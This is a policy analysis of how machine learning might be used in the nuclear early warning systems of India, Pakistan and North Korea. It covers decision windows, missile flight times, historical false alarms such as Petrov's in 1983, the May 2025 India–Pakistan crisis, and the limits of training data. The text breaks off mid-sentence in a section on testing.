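# Machine learning in the nuclear early warning systems of India, Pakistan and North Korea

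## What does a nuclear early warning system do, and why are newer nuclear powers a special case?

A nuclear early warning system consists of the sensors, communication links and people that detect a missile attack and report it to those who decide on a response. The idea dates from the 1950s. The first systems, according to the Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*, looked for bomber formations, and large ground radars later scanned for missiles rising over the horizon. Such a system gives leaders a decision window, the time between a credible warning and the missile's arrival. If the window is long, they can check the report, call their advisers or wait.

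The newer nuclear powers are India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three states that joined the declared nuclear-armed group in the quarter-century before 2020 (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*). India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, though India had exploded a single device in 1974, and North Korea held its first test in 2006. Between the 1998 tests and 2003, India and Pakistan had two major military crises, both with prominent nuclear threats (Ramana and Mian, 2003, *The nuclear confrontation in South Asia*). This report covers China and Israel only as comparisons or suppliers. China has had the bomb since 1964 and has far greater means to build a warning system than the newer powers. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, has sold radars to India.

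### One warning, from launch to decision

The American system is the clearest example because it is the best documented. When a long-range missile leaves its silo, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its exhaust against the background of the earth. American satellites have done this since 1970, according to FAS's *Defense Support Program*. On the newer satellites, one sensor scans the earth continuously and another stares at areas of interest. The satellite processes part of the signal on board and sends down both the events it has detected and the raw data, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System*.

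Ground radars then do much of the tracking and classification. Their computers follow several objects at once, sort them by type and calculate where each came from and where it will land. The U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* calls the operation "semi-automatic," with trained people setting priorities and making the final check on whether a warning is valid.

Analysts at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, then judge whether the track is an attack. They compare the satellite's report with the radar's and check the predicted target. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, call this pairing of heat and radar detection "dual phenomenology". It is useful because an anomaly that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other at the same time. But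 even when both sensors detect a missile, its purpose may be unclear. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but still lack the political and military context that would show whether a launch is a threat.

In 1980, US warnings went up to leaders through three levels of conference call, which *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs from declassified documents. The lowest, a Missile Display Conference among four command centres, took place some 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, and fewer than 100 of the events behind these calls looked potentially threatening to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in officers up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and triggered protective steps, such as launching airborne command posts. The president would have joined only the third,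 a Missile Attack Conference, which nobody had ever convened. In Russia, by contrast, Hruby and Miller report that an automated warning goes to the leadership while the duty officer can argue on a separate channel for blocking it as a suspected error.

The decision itself belongs to the leaders. They can wait, put forces on alert, or order a strike.

### What each sensor can see

Infrared satellites give the earliest notice of a launch, and they can detect shorter-range missiles as well as intercontinental ones. In January 2020, American satellites detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles aimed at US personnel in Iraq, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS. The satellites follow a missile by the radiation of its exhaust plume, as the AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning* (2003) explains, and the plume disappears when the motor burns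 out. After that, the predicted impact point depends on what the satellite saw during the first part of the flight. A dual-capable missile, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, looks much the same from orbit with either one.

A ground radar can follow a warhead after the motor has stopped, but only above the horizon. Because the earth curves, the radar cannot see an object at distance *d* until the object has climbed to a height of roughly *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is the earth's radius, about 6,370 km. That height is about 20 km at a distance of 500 km, and more than 300 km at 2,000 km. A missile from a neighbouring country therefore comes into view early in its flight, whereas one from another continent may be well on its way before any radar detects it. The neighbour's missile also arrives much sooner, which cancels most of the benefit. Radars can also misclassify what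 they detect. In 1960 an American radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

A radar on an aircraft flying at 10 km has a horizon of about 350 km, so it can detect low-flying aircraft and cruise missiles that would be below a ground radar's horizon. But the aircraft has to land and refuel, so a small fleet cannot watch a long border day and night.

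Only intelligence reports can give warning before a launch. An analyst quoted by the Gulf Times expected "a huge signature" if the Russian directorate that controls nuclear weapons began preparing them. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, can hide between moves and gives away much less. According to *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, the road-mobile launchers of North Korea's KN-08 missile made timely warning before a launch harder and left very little time after one. Intelligence is also ambiguous, because preparations for an exercise resemble preparations for war. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet leaders worried in 1983 that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an invasion.

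### Why a leader might not wait

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Leaders who trust this capability can wait to see whether a dubious warning is real, but those who do not may turn to launch on warning, a posture of firing after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. They usually distrust it because they fear counterforce, an attack on their nuclear weapons and command system. Decapitation is a type of counterforce meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order nuclear use.

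Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) similarly describes the broader idea of strategic stability as a condition in which two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt, even in a crisis, and war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. Good warning supports crisis stability because a leader who expects to see an attack coming has less reason to fear a surprise. But under a launch-on-warning posture, a false warning could start a war.

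No equipment setting can eliminate both missed launches and false alarms. If engineers lower the brightness at which a satellite reports a launch, it will miss fewer missiles but report more sunlit clouds as launches.

### Two false alarms

Sunlit clouds probably caused the best-known false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that checked reports from Oko, a new Soviet satellite system. A siren sounded and a screen showed a missile launch from the United States. The system then reported four more launches, and the computer rated the reliability of the alert "highest", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. Forden and colleagues think that the satellite, the American missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up so that high clouds over the field reflected sunlight into the satellite's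 infrared sensors. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out such background light.

Petrov reported a malfunction. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. It also bothered him that the alert had passed all of its 28 or 29 levels of checks. Radar operators told him that they saw nothing, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because radar would not have detected a real attack in the first minutes either. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the satellites gave perhaps 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most 15. Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. He knew that he had been right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

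This is the standard example of a person overruling a machine, though popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with saving the world. The alerts went to the General Staff automatically, according to Russia Matters. Several command posts ranked above his, and it is doubtful that Soviet leaders would have fired before the first explosions on their own soil. Still, with only minutes to decide, he told his superiors that the computer was wrong, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

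American officers had handled a false alarm less well three years earlier. At about 2:25 on the morning of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28 because no sensor had detected anything, and at 2:40 it assessed the warning as false. Yet at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm lasted a little over half an hour. Investigators blamed a 47-cent computer chip that randomly put the digit 2 into messages about the number of incoming missiles.

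*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes from this that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operators had satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but they kept giving weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists required it.

### Written rules and learned patterns

Neither alarm involved machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues write that both superpowers saw a role for automation in their nuclear systems as early as the 1960s, and that they automated detection so that radar data would reach decision-makers sooner. This traditional software follows rules that people write by hand. A much simplified rule for a satellite might be to report a launch if a heat source is brighter than a set level, lasts longer than a set number of seconds and moves like a rocket. If a cloud causes a false alarm, an engineer can read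 the rule, find the condition that the cloud met and add an exception. Soviet engineers did something like this after 1983. They rewrote the program to filter out reflections, and the next year they apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a second angle.

Machine learning derives a model from examples instead of relying on hand-written rules. In the most common method, engineers collect many recordings, label each one ("launch" or "no launch"), and let an algorithm adjust the model's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The resulting model captures statistical relationships in past data, and its output for a new signal is in effect a probability. It can pick up patterns that nobody knows how to write down, which is why the method has overtaken hand-written software at recognising images and other signals. However,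 training doesn't produce a rule that engineers can read. Boulanin and colleagues stress that engineers can observe the model's inputs and outputs but have great difficulty telling what it has learned or how it will treat a signal unlike those in its training data.

Hruby and Miller point out that rule-based systems are brittle too, failing in conditions nobody wrote a rule for, just as learned systems fail in situations they were not trained for. Hruby and Miller also cite specialists who expect AI in nuclear systems to stay mostly rule-based because the consequences of failure would be so severe. Perhaps the stronger reason for caution is that an officer could hardly know a learned model the way Petrov knew Oko, since even the model's builders do not. Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's program, and he knew that the system had technical limits.

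### What sets the newer nuclear powers apart

Time, independent sensors and several layers of command helped the Cold War alarms end harmlessly. India, Pakistan and North Korea appear to have less of all three. Estimates of how much less rely partly on inference, because much of their nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or prevent nuclear use) is secret.

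Their short decision windows are the best established of the three traits because they follow largely from geography. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculate that a missile fired between India and Pakistan could arrive in as little as 300 seconds. The American alarm of June 1980 lasted at least six times as long. Petrov made sure by waiting to see whether anything exploded, which would not help a leader who expected to be among the first targets.

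Newer nuclear powers also have few sensors, which limits their use of sensor fusion, the combining of several sensors' reports into one assessment. The Soviet remedy of a second satellite at a different angle requires a fleet of satellites. If only one radar covers an approach, a fault in that radar and an attack may look alike on the screen, and software that reads the radar's output has nothing to check it against.

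The third trait is little redundancy in command. In 1980 NORAD could tell Strategic Air Command that its display was wrong because the two had separate centres and separate access to data. A state with few command posts and few links between them has fewer places where someone might catch an error. It also has more to fear from decapitation, which creates pressure to give lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation).

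Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm is also weaker in these conditions. Five missiles made no sense as an opening attack on the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads in silos, submarines and bombers, but five missiles heading for Islamabad, New Delhi or Pyongyang could be a serious attempt to destroy the government.

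## How much time would leaders have?

A leader's decision window cannot be longer than the missile's flight time. Sargodha, an air base in Pakistan, is about 600 km from New Delhi, and Agra, in India, is about the same distance from Lahore. Basic physics gives a fair estimate of the flight time for both routes.

### Flight time from first principles

Once its motor has burned out, a ballistic missile moves like a thrown stone. Suppose that it starts from flat ground at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees, and that only gravity acts on it. Its upward speed is *v*/√2. Gravity removes *g* = 9.81 metres per second of that speed every second, so the missile climbs for *v*/(√2*g*) seconds, falls for the same time, and lands after *t* = √2*v*/*g*. Meanwhile it moves forward at *v*/√2 and covers a distance *d* = *v*²/*g*. Eliminating *v* gives

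*t* = √(2*d*/*g*)

A missile takes about 350 seconds to fly 600 km. It needs a speed of 2.4 km per second and peaks at an altitude of 150 km. A missile fired from Pyongyang at Seoul, about 195 km away, takes about 200 seconds, as does a South Korean missile going the other way.

Flight time grows only with the square root of distance, because a missile needs a higher launch speed to travel farther. The distance from Sargodha to Delhi is about 7% of the distance between the American and Soviet missile fields and their targets, but the flight takes roughly a quarter as long.

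The formula leaves out the powered climb, the atmosphere, and the earth's curvature and rotation. In their detailed 2003 study of the South Asian case, Mian and colleagues add a minute each for the climb and re-entry, which brings the 600 km flight to about eight minutes. Rotation changes that time by about 12 seconds, and curvature matters only on longer routes (at 2,000 km the exact formula gives 701 seconds of unpowered flight, compared with 645 for the simple one). The Korean figure of 200 seconds is rougher and gives just the scale, because a missile on that route would peak at only about 49 km and spend much of the trip under power or in the atmosphere.

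An attacker can also shorten the flight by firing at a flatter angle. For a launch angle γ the formula becomes *t* = √(2*d* tan γ/*g*), so the flight time falls as the angle does. At 30 degrees instead of 45, a missile covers the 600 km in about 266 seconds instead of 350 and needs only 7% more speed. The attacker therefore needs a missile with range to spare, and the missile flies through thicker air, which slows it down.

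The simple formula is not accurate enough for these low flights, so Mian and colleagues simulated the flight numerically, accounting for thrust, drag and the shrinking weight of fuel. Their hypothetical missile was loosely modelled on Pakistan's Ghauri, with a one-tonne payload, 13 tonnes of fuel and a 95-second burn. Fired for maximum range, it flew 1,082 km in 556 seconds and rose to 250 km. Fired for minimum time on a flattened path (a "depressed trajectory"), it flew 611 km in 312 seconds and never rose above 54 km. The widely quoted figure of 300 seconds comes from this second flight and is best read as a plausible worst case. Mian and colleagues did not calculate the heating on re-entry, though they expected a thin protective layer on the nose to deal with it.

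### What radars and satellites could contribute

By 2002 India had bought Green Pine, an Israeli radar designed to detect missiles. Most of its specifications were secret, so Mian and colleagues assumed values, guided by two better-known American radars. With those values, the radar could detect a whole missile from the side at nearly 2,300 km, but a bare warhead approaching nose-first at only 229 km.

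Early in the flight, then, the radar has enough power to detect the missile, but the horizon limits its view. Mian and colleagues assume the beam stays at least three degrees above horizontal to avoid echoes from the ground. Because of this tilt and the earth's curvature, a radar at Ambala, an Indian air base 437 km from Sargodha, can't detect anything below about 38 km above Sargodha. A missile heading for Delhi gets closer to the radar as it climbs, so the radar can detect it at a height of 30.5 km, 87 seconds after launch. That assumes the radar is directly on the missile's path, and one off to the side may detect it later.

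Both countries test missiles, so after detecting an object, the radar has to track it long enough to show that it is heading for a target on Indian soil. Mian and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20 seconds, which means a warning would come about 110 seconds after launch at the earliest.

An infrared satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, could detect the missile between half a minute and a minute sooner than the radar. The horizon does not hide the missile from the satellite, but water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of the plume's heat near the ground, and clouds block it. The satellite can therefore detect the missile reliably only above the clouds, half a minute to a minute after launch. American and Soviet satellites, watching for missiles from another continent, saved several minutes. In South Asia a satellite would be useful mainly as a second, independent check.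 One satellite might not be enough even for that, because reflected sunlight can temporarily blind it.

Companies that sell such sensors are more hopeful. In The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026), the chief executive of Digantara, an Indian company working on missile detection from space, says that the radar-based interceptions of May 2025 all took place during re-entry, the last phase of flight, and that earlier detection limits escalation. Even if he is right about the interceptions, radar may detect a missile minutes before it is shot down during re-entry. The calculation for Ambala suggests that a satellite would detect a missile less than a minute earlier than a well-placed radar would.

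### A budget for 300 seconds

The fastest flight to New Delhi divides up as follows.

| Seconds after launch | What happens | Could software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 87 | The missile climbs into the radar's view | No. A satellite could cut it to between 30 and 60 seconds |
| 87 to about 110 | The radar tracks the missile and fixes its course | Slightly |
| About 110 to 300 | Officers check the warning and reach the leaders, who decide and send any order | The checking and the messages, yes. The deciding, no |

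In the last row, people have about 190 seconds for everything they do. For comparison, an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Mian and colleagues describe the American procedure, which the analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed from interviews with former NORAD officers. NORAD has three minutes to judge whether a satellite report is sound. The president and his advisers then have perhaps ten minutes to deliberate. Issuing launch orders takes about two minutes, and firing the land-based missiles takes three more.

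NORAD's three minutes alone would use up nearly all of the 190 seconds, and checking can take longer. During a false alarm in 1980, the NORAD director reported signs of an attack from satellites and radars, but operators at the ground stations had received no such data. NORAD missed its three-minute deadline and took eight minutes to establish that the warning was false. On the Delhi timetable, where checking could start only about 110 seconds after launch, an eight-minute check would end nearly five minutes after a real missile had landed.

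Mian and colleagues conclude that leaders would have no time to consult or deliberate, and that any response "would have to be predetermined and automatic". This is right for the flattened trajectory. On an ordinary eight-minute flight, about six minutes remain after the radar warning, which is more than the three minutes Russian procedure allows leaders to approve a launch. But Russian leaders get their three minutes after others have checked the warning, whereas in South Asia the six minutes must include the checking.

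A predetermined response could be to absorb the attack and decide afterwards, in which case the warning changes little, or it could be to launch on warning. Launching on warning would be impossible with American timings, because sending the orders and firing the missiles takes five minutes, which is longer than the time left. A state that wanted to launch within 190 seconds would have to keep its weapons at very high readiness and settle most of the decision in advance.

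The third use for a warning is missile defence. India's defence research organisation claimed that its planned shield would destroy a missile three minutes after radar detected it, according to Scientific American's *Perilous Pursuit* (2008). That would be about 267 seconds into the fastest flight, with half a minute to spare, so the crew would have almost no time to wait for anyone to confirm the alarm. If the alarm were false, Pakistan might mistake the interceptor for an attack.

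Software could give leaders more time mainly by shortening the check that officers make on a warning. If officers in Delhi took three minutes over it, as NORAD does, their leaders would have about ten seconds left. If software cut the check to 30 seconds, the leaders would have more than two and a half minutes. Software can do less at the other steps. Perfect tracking software would save at most 20 seconds, less than a satellite would, and no software can make a missile rise above the horizon sooner or a prime minister think faster. The time saved in checking is a fair argument for automation in South Asia, but the check is also when people catch false alarms, so a faster one helps only if it is about as good as the slow one.

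### Cruise missiles and unknown warheads

The time estimate so far is for a ballistic missile, which has to rise high enough for a distant radar to detect it. A cruise missile flies under power through the atmosphere and can stay close to the ground. Scientific American notes that Pakistan tested one soon after India acquired its early-warning radar.

The best-known example in the region is BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* (2026) puts its speed at 2.8 to 3.5 times that of sound and its flight time from northern or central India to Pakistan at two to five minutes. The essay allows 60 to 90 seconds for detecting and identifying a fast, low-flying target, and estimates that 30 seconds to three minutes would remain. Pakistan's cruise missiles are slower than sound and take 10 to 15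 minutes to reach India.

The slower missile doesn't necessarily give more warning. An Indian analysis published by USI of India, a military think tank, argues that radar and infrared sensors can detect BrahMos from far away because it has to climb and descend and its speed makes it very hot. A slower missile gives off less heat. If it also stays low, the defender may detect it only in the last minute or two of its flight, however long it has been in the air.

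Radar may also be unable to show whether a dual-capable missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It measures where an object is, how fast it is moving and how strongly it reflects, and these values may be the same with either warhead. The officer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of missiles, the apparent target, and any intelligence on whether the other side has been moving warheads out of storage. A single missile aimed at an airfield suggests a conventional strike, but a nuclear strike on that airfield would look the same. Better detection does not resolve this, because even when the sensors work perfectly, the officer cannot be sure which warhead the missile carries until it lands.

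The ambiguity extends to missiles that may have no nuclear role. The essay counts BrahMos as dual-capable, although India has never announced a nuclear version. A Pakistani officer watching a radar track cannot confirm that there isn't one.

### The strike on Nur Khan

This problem arose in May 2025. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought for four days. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* reports that India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, but also warns of severe gaps in the public data and of misinformation about what happened.

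One of the targets was Nur Khan, a major air base in Rawalpindi, next to Islamabad. The base is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Mian (2012), in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, explains that this body acts as secretariat to Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. A missile heading for Nur Khan could therefore look like the start of a decapitation strike, whatever India intended.

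In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, told a Pakistani television channel that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos coming towards the base might carry a nuclear warhead. He called this "a dangerous situation" and said a misunderstanding could have led to nuclear war, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025). Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond* instead translates him as saying that Pakistan had that long to determine "whether it was an atomic war".

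This is one politician's account, given some weeks after the event, and no published radar record supports it. Sanaullah had a reason to present the Indian strike as reckless, and Indian outlets had a reason to repeat his remark, since it made Pakistan's defences look helpless. Sanaullah also didn't say whether he was counting from detection, from identification or from when the report reached a senior officer.

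Simple geometry shows that a warning of 30 to 45 seconds is possible. A radar antenna 20 m above flat ground can detect a missile flying at 50 m from about 41 km away, and one flying at 15 m from about 30 km. At nearly a kilometre per second, BrahMos covers those distances in roughly 30 to 45 seconds. But that assumes a radar at the base itself, and radars nearer the border, or on aircraft, should have picked the missile up earlier. According to the Pakistani military's timing, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, the BrahMos that India launched by accident in 2022 spent 3 minutes and 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace. So 30 to 45 seconds could be the true interval between a late detection and impact, the time left once officers had identified the missile, or a loose way of saying that there was hardly any time. The essay on systemic compression likewise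 treats the figure as a reported perception.

According to *Delhi-bound Fatah-II missile shot down over Sirsa*, in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, Indian radars detected a Pakistani ballistic missile heading for the capital region during the same conflict, and air defences shot it down over the state of Haryana. The Indian crews also had to act before anyone could inspect the warhead.

### Why the published figures differ

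Estimates of the time available to leaders in South Asia range from seconds to 15 minutes. Most are compatible, because they are for different missiles and routes, and because some cover the whole flight while others cover only the time left after detection.

A figure of three minutes, for example, comes from Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004), in *When early warning is no warning*, a newspaper article that explains the results of their 2003 paper. They start from a flight time of less than five minutes, subtract a minute and a half for detection, and conclude that everything else would have to happen within three minutes. They allow up to nine minutes for the most distant targets in the region. Quoting "three minutes" as a flight time and then subtracting time for radar detection counts the detection delay twice.

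| Figure | What it counts | Missile and route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 45 seconds | Time to judge the warhead, as one politician described it | BrahMos, to Nur Khan | NDTV |
| 2 to 5 minutes | Whole flight | BrahMos, northern or central India to Pakistan | *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* |
| Within 3 minutes | Time left after detection | Ballistic, flattened path, 600 km | Mian and colleagues, 2004 article |
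| About 5 minutes | Whole flight | Ballistic, flattened path, 600 km | Mian and colleagues |
| About 8 minutes | Whole flight | Ballistic, ordinary path, 600 km | Mian and colleagues |
| 10 to 15 minutes | Whole flight | Subsonic cruise missile, Pakistan to India | *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* |

NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, estimates that a nuclear-armed Shaheen missile fired from inside Pakistan would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and that India's short-range Pralay would hit Islamabad in less than six. These times run from launch to impact, and a flatter path would shorten them. If a radar needed 110 seconds to determine the Shaheen's course, as in the Ambala example, India would have a little over five minutes left.

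India is also better placed than Pakistan to gain time through distance. Mian and colleagues estimate that a missile fired from near Karachi would take about 13 minutes to travel the roughly 2,000 km to Thiruvananthapuram, in the far south of India. An alternative command post there could give India five more minutes than it would have in New Delhi, which is more than any software could save on the flight to the capital. Pakistan has no comparable place for one because it is long and narrow and runs alongside the Indian border.

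## What could machine learning add to missile warning, and where would it fail?

A learned model could separate a launch from the background, classify the object, predict where it will land and combine reports from several sensors. It could also spot launch preparations in satellite images well before any launch. States do not publish how well their warning systems perform, so most of the evidence comes from academic work on similar problems.

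### Finding a launch against the background

From orbit, a distant heat source may fill only a few pixels. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey that lists early warning among the uses of this research, says such a target is hard to find because its signal is weak compared with the surrounding clutter and it has no clear shape or texture. Coastlines and bright urban heat sources can hide an aircraft, according to *Infrared Small Target Detection Method Fusing Accurate Registration and Weighted Difference*. The satellite also creates clutter. If its line of sight shakes slightly, a pixel that was pointing at dark sea may point at bright cloud and light up, although nothing below has changed. *Jitter-Caused Clutter and Drift-Caused Clutter of Staring Infrared Sensor in Geostationary Orbit* explains that this matters more as sensors become sharper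 and more sensitive.

A typical learned detector takes an infrared image and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a target. Software then reports the pixels above a threshold, often 0.5. Engineers need many images with the true targets marked to train the detector.

One of the best detectors, in *From Points to Targets* (2026), found 98.5% of targets with a false-alarm rate of at most 20 pixels in a million. At that rate, a million-pixel sensor that delivers an image every ten seconds could produce up to 20 false pixels in each of its 8,640 daily images. A warning system therefore cannot rely on single images, and has to check whether a hot spot persists and moves like a rocket.

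Detectors also tend to do worse on unfamiliar scenes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retrained 14 detectors under the same settings and tested them on three public image collections. On images from the collection it was trained on, DNANet, a strong detector, falsely marked about 14 pixels per million. On images from another collection, it falsely marked 121 per million, and its detection rate fell from 91% to 85%. With a different pair of collections, the rate of false pixels for ACM, an older detector, rose from 93 to 2,601 per million. Background clutter was the main cause of false detections.

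However, detectors trained on the most difficult collection, which included woods and buildings as well as sky, often did better on an easier, unfamiliar collection than on their own. A few even beat detectors trained on the easier one. So engineers may be able to make up for some missing data by training on a wider range of scenes. Newer methods help too. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports that adding its method to existing detectors prevented more than half of their false alarms on unfamiliar scenes.

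These collections are only a rough guide to missile warning. A large rocket's plume is much brighter than most small targets, so a similar model would probably detect it more easily than these scores suggest. A short-range missile with a small motor, seen through thin cloud, would be harder to detect.

Wildfire detection is a closer civilian comparison because it also involves rare heat sources, infrared images from orbit and little time. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes models of less than a megabyte, small enough to run on the satellite. The models first learned to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled images, and then to find fires. A state with few recordings of launches could use the same method if it had an infrared satellite, which would collect unlabelled background images all day.

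### Classifying the object and predicting its path

After a radar detects an object, a model can help classify it. Some radars measure how strongly an object reflects at each point along the line of sight. The resulting profile contains information about the object's size, shape and structure, according to *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network*. A model trained on labelled profiles can estimate the type of object, but it needs examples from many angles because a missile's profile differs between the nose and the side. A simpler approach uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi reports that Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the U.S. Space Force in 2024 to reduce the number of false missile tracks.

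Decoys make classification harder because in space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. They are less of a problem on the fastest route from Sargodha to Delhi, where the missile stays below about 54 km and the air would slow a light decoy much more than a warhead. Any country that can build a long-range missile and a warhead small enough for it, such as North Korea, could also build effective countermeasures, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026).

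Once a ballistic missile's motor has burned out, its impact point can be predicted mostly with physics, so a learned model can add little accuracy. Measurement quality limits the prediction. In the simple formula from the previous section, range is *v*²/*g*, so a 1% error in speed produces a 2% error in range. Over 600 km, that is an error of 12 km, which is too large to distinguish an air base on the edge of a capital from the capital itself.

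A model can speed up the calculation, however. *Virtual Target Trajectory Prediction for Stochastic Targets* (2025) describes one that was trained on simulated ballistic flights and could then produce 10,000 possible positions in 0.27 seconds. The original simulation took 178 seconds, nearly as long as officers and leaders in Delhi would have between a radar warning and the fastest missile's arrival. But the comparison overstates the model's advantage, because ordinary tracking software can calculate one path quickly without running thousands of simulations. The model adds a quick estimate of the uncertainty, but it will reproduce any error in the simulation.

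Predicting the paths of missiles that manoeuvre is a more promising use, because a simple formula cannot do it. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) presents a neural network that predicts the paths of missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound. It, too, relies on simulated flights. The other side's designers decide how the real missile turns, and if it turns in ways that the simulation did not include, the prediction may be badly wrong.

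### Combining sensors and spotting preparations

Sensor fusion starts with deciding whether two reports are about the same object. Software then combines them, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. If a satellite and a radar estimate the same position with independent errors of variance σ₁² and σ₂², the best weighted average has variance

1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is smaller than either. This works only if the software has realistic values for the errors. A learned model could adjust the weights to the conditions, for instance by giving a satellite less weight when reflected sunlight is likely. For that it needs recordings of the same events from both sensors, which are scarcer than recordings from either one.

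Even the United States is still looking for better tools. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon wants AI that can reduce confusion in missile defence. Agahi describes the aim as combining satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finding connections that analysts might miss.

Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty equipment from unusual patterns in its readings. In June 1980, such software might have flagged that the number of missiles on the display kept changing erratically although no sensor had detected any. A simple rule comparing the display with the sensor data would also have caught this, so machine learning isn't always the right remedy.

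A model can look for launch preparations by comparing two satellite images of the same base and marking what has changed. Radar images are especially useful because they can be taken at night and through cloud. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for SAR Images*, a review of such methods, covers civilian examples like oil spills and floods. Researchers trained and tested one oil-spill detector on 1,786 satellite images. People can confirm a spill or a flood afterwards, but preparations for a nuclear launch are rare and secret, so a model would have few reliably labelled images to learn from. It could more realistically learn how a base looks on ordinary days and flag anything different. An analyst would still have to decide whether the activity was an exercise.

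This could give hours or days of notice instead of seconds, if a satellite passes over at the right time. It could also help an attacker find mobile launchers.

### The case for using it

Machine learning could help satellites detect launches somewhat earlier. If a model separates launches from clutter more reliably, engineers can lower the detection threshold without adding false alarms, so the satellite can report fainter plumes. In South Asia, the gain would probably be seconds, because clouds and the air near the ground would still hide the first part of the flight.

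Machine learning could save more time when officers check a warning. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could reduce the risk of escalation by giving leaders more time. In about a second, a model could compare a hot spot with known missile plumes, check whether the sun's position could have caused a reflection, and search the radar data for a matching track. If software dismisses a false alarm in 20 seconds, the alarm may never reach a leader.

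Software can also prevent some human errors. It applies the same test throughout a night shift and always checks the second sensor. A program that gave the sensor data proper weight might have ended the alarm of June 1980 sooner, if people had believed it. Hruby and Miller say hand-written rules are just as consistent, so learned models have a clear advantage only where the patterns are too complicated to write down.

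### The missing training data

No archive of real nuclear missile attacks exists, so engineers have to train their models on missile tests, space launches, conventional attacks and simulations. Launches are easier to simulate because, as Hruby and Miller note, recordings of their signatures exist and engineers can supplement them by modelling the combustion of newer or less tested missiles. Failures of warning systems are harder to simulate because there are few examples, and engineers may not think of every kind of failure.

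In the false alarm of September 1983, Oko reported sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. A model trained on many recordings of sunlit clouds might have recognised the reflections. But Oko was new and relatively untested, as Messmer notes, so its designers would have had few such recordings, perhaps none from the angle that caused the trouble. A learned model could have made the same mistake as the hand-written program.

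Most recordings are also made in peacetime, whereas in a crisis aircraft fly unusual routes, forces disperse, and both sides may jam radars or fire conventional missiles. Messmer warns that a model trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misinterpret signals in a nuclear one. The fighting of May 2025 presumably gave India and Pakistan useful recordings of missiles in combat, but it lasted only four days and the attacks were conventional.

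Testing takes even more data than one might expect. Suppose that a model detects every launch in a series of *n* independent tests. To claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of such launches, engineers need

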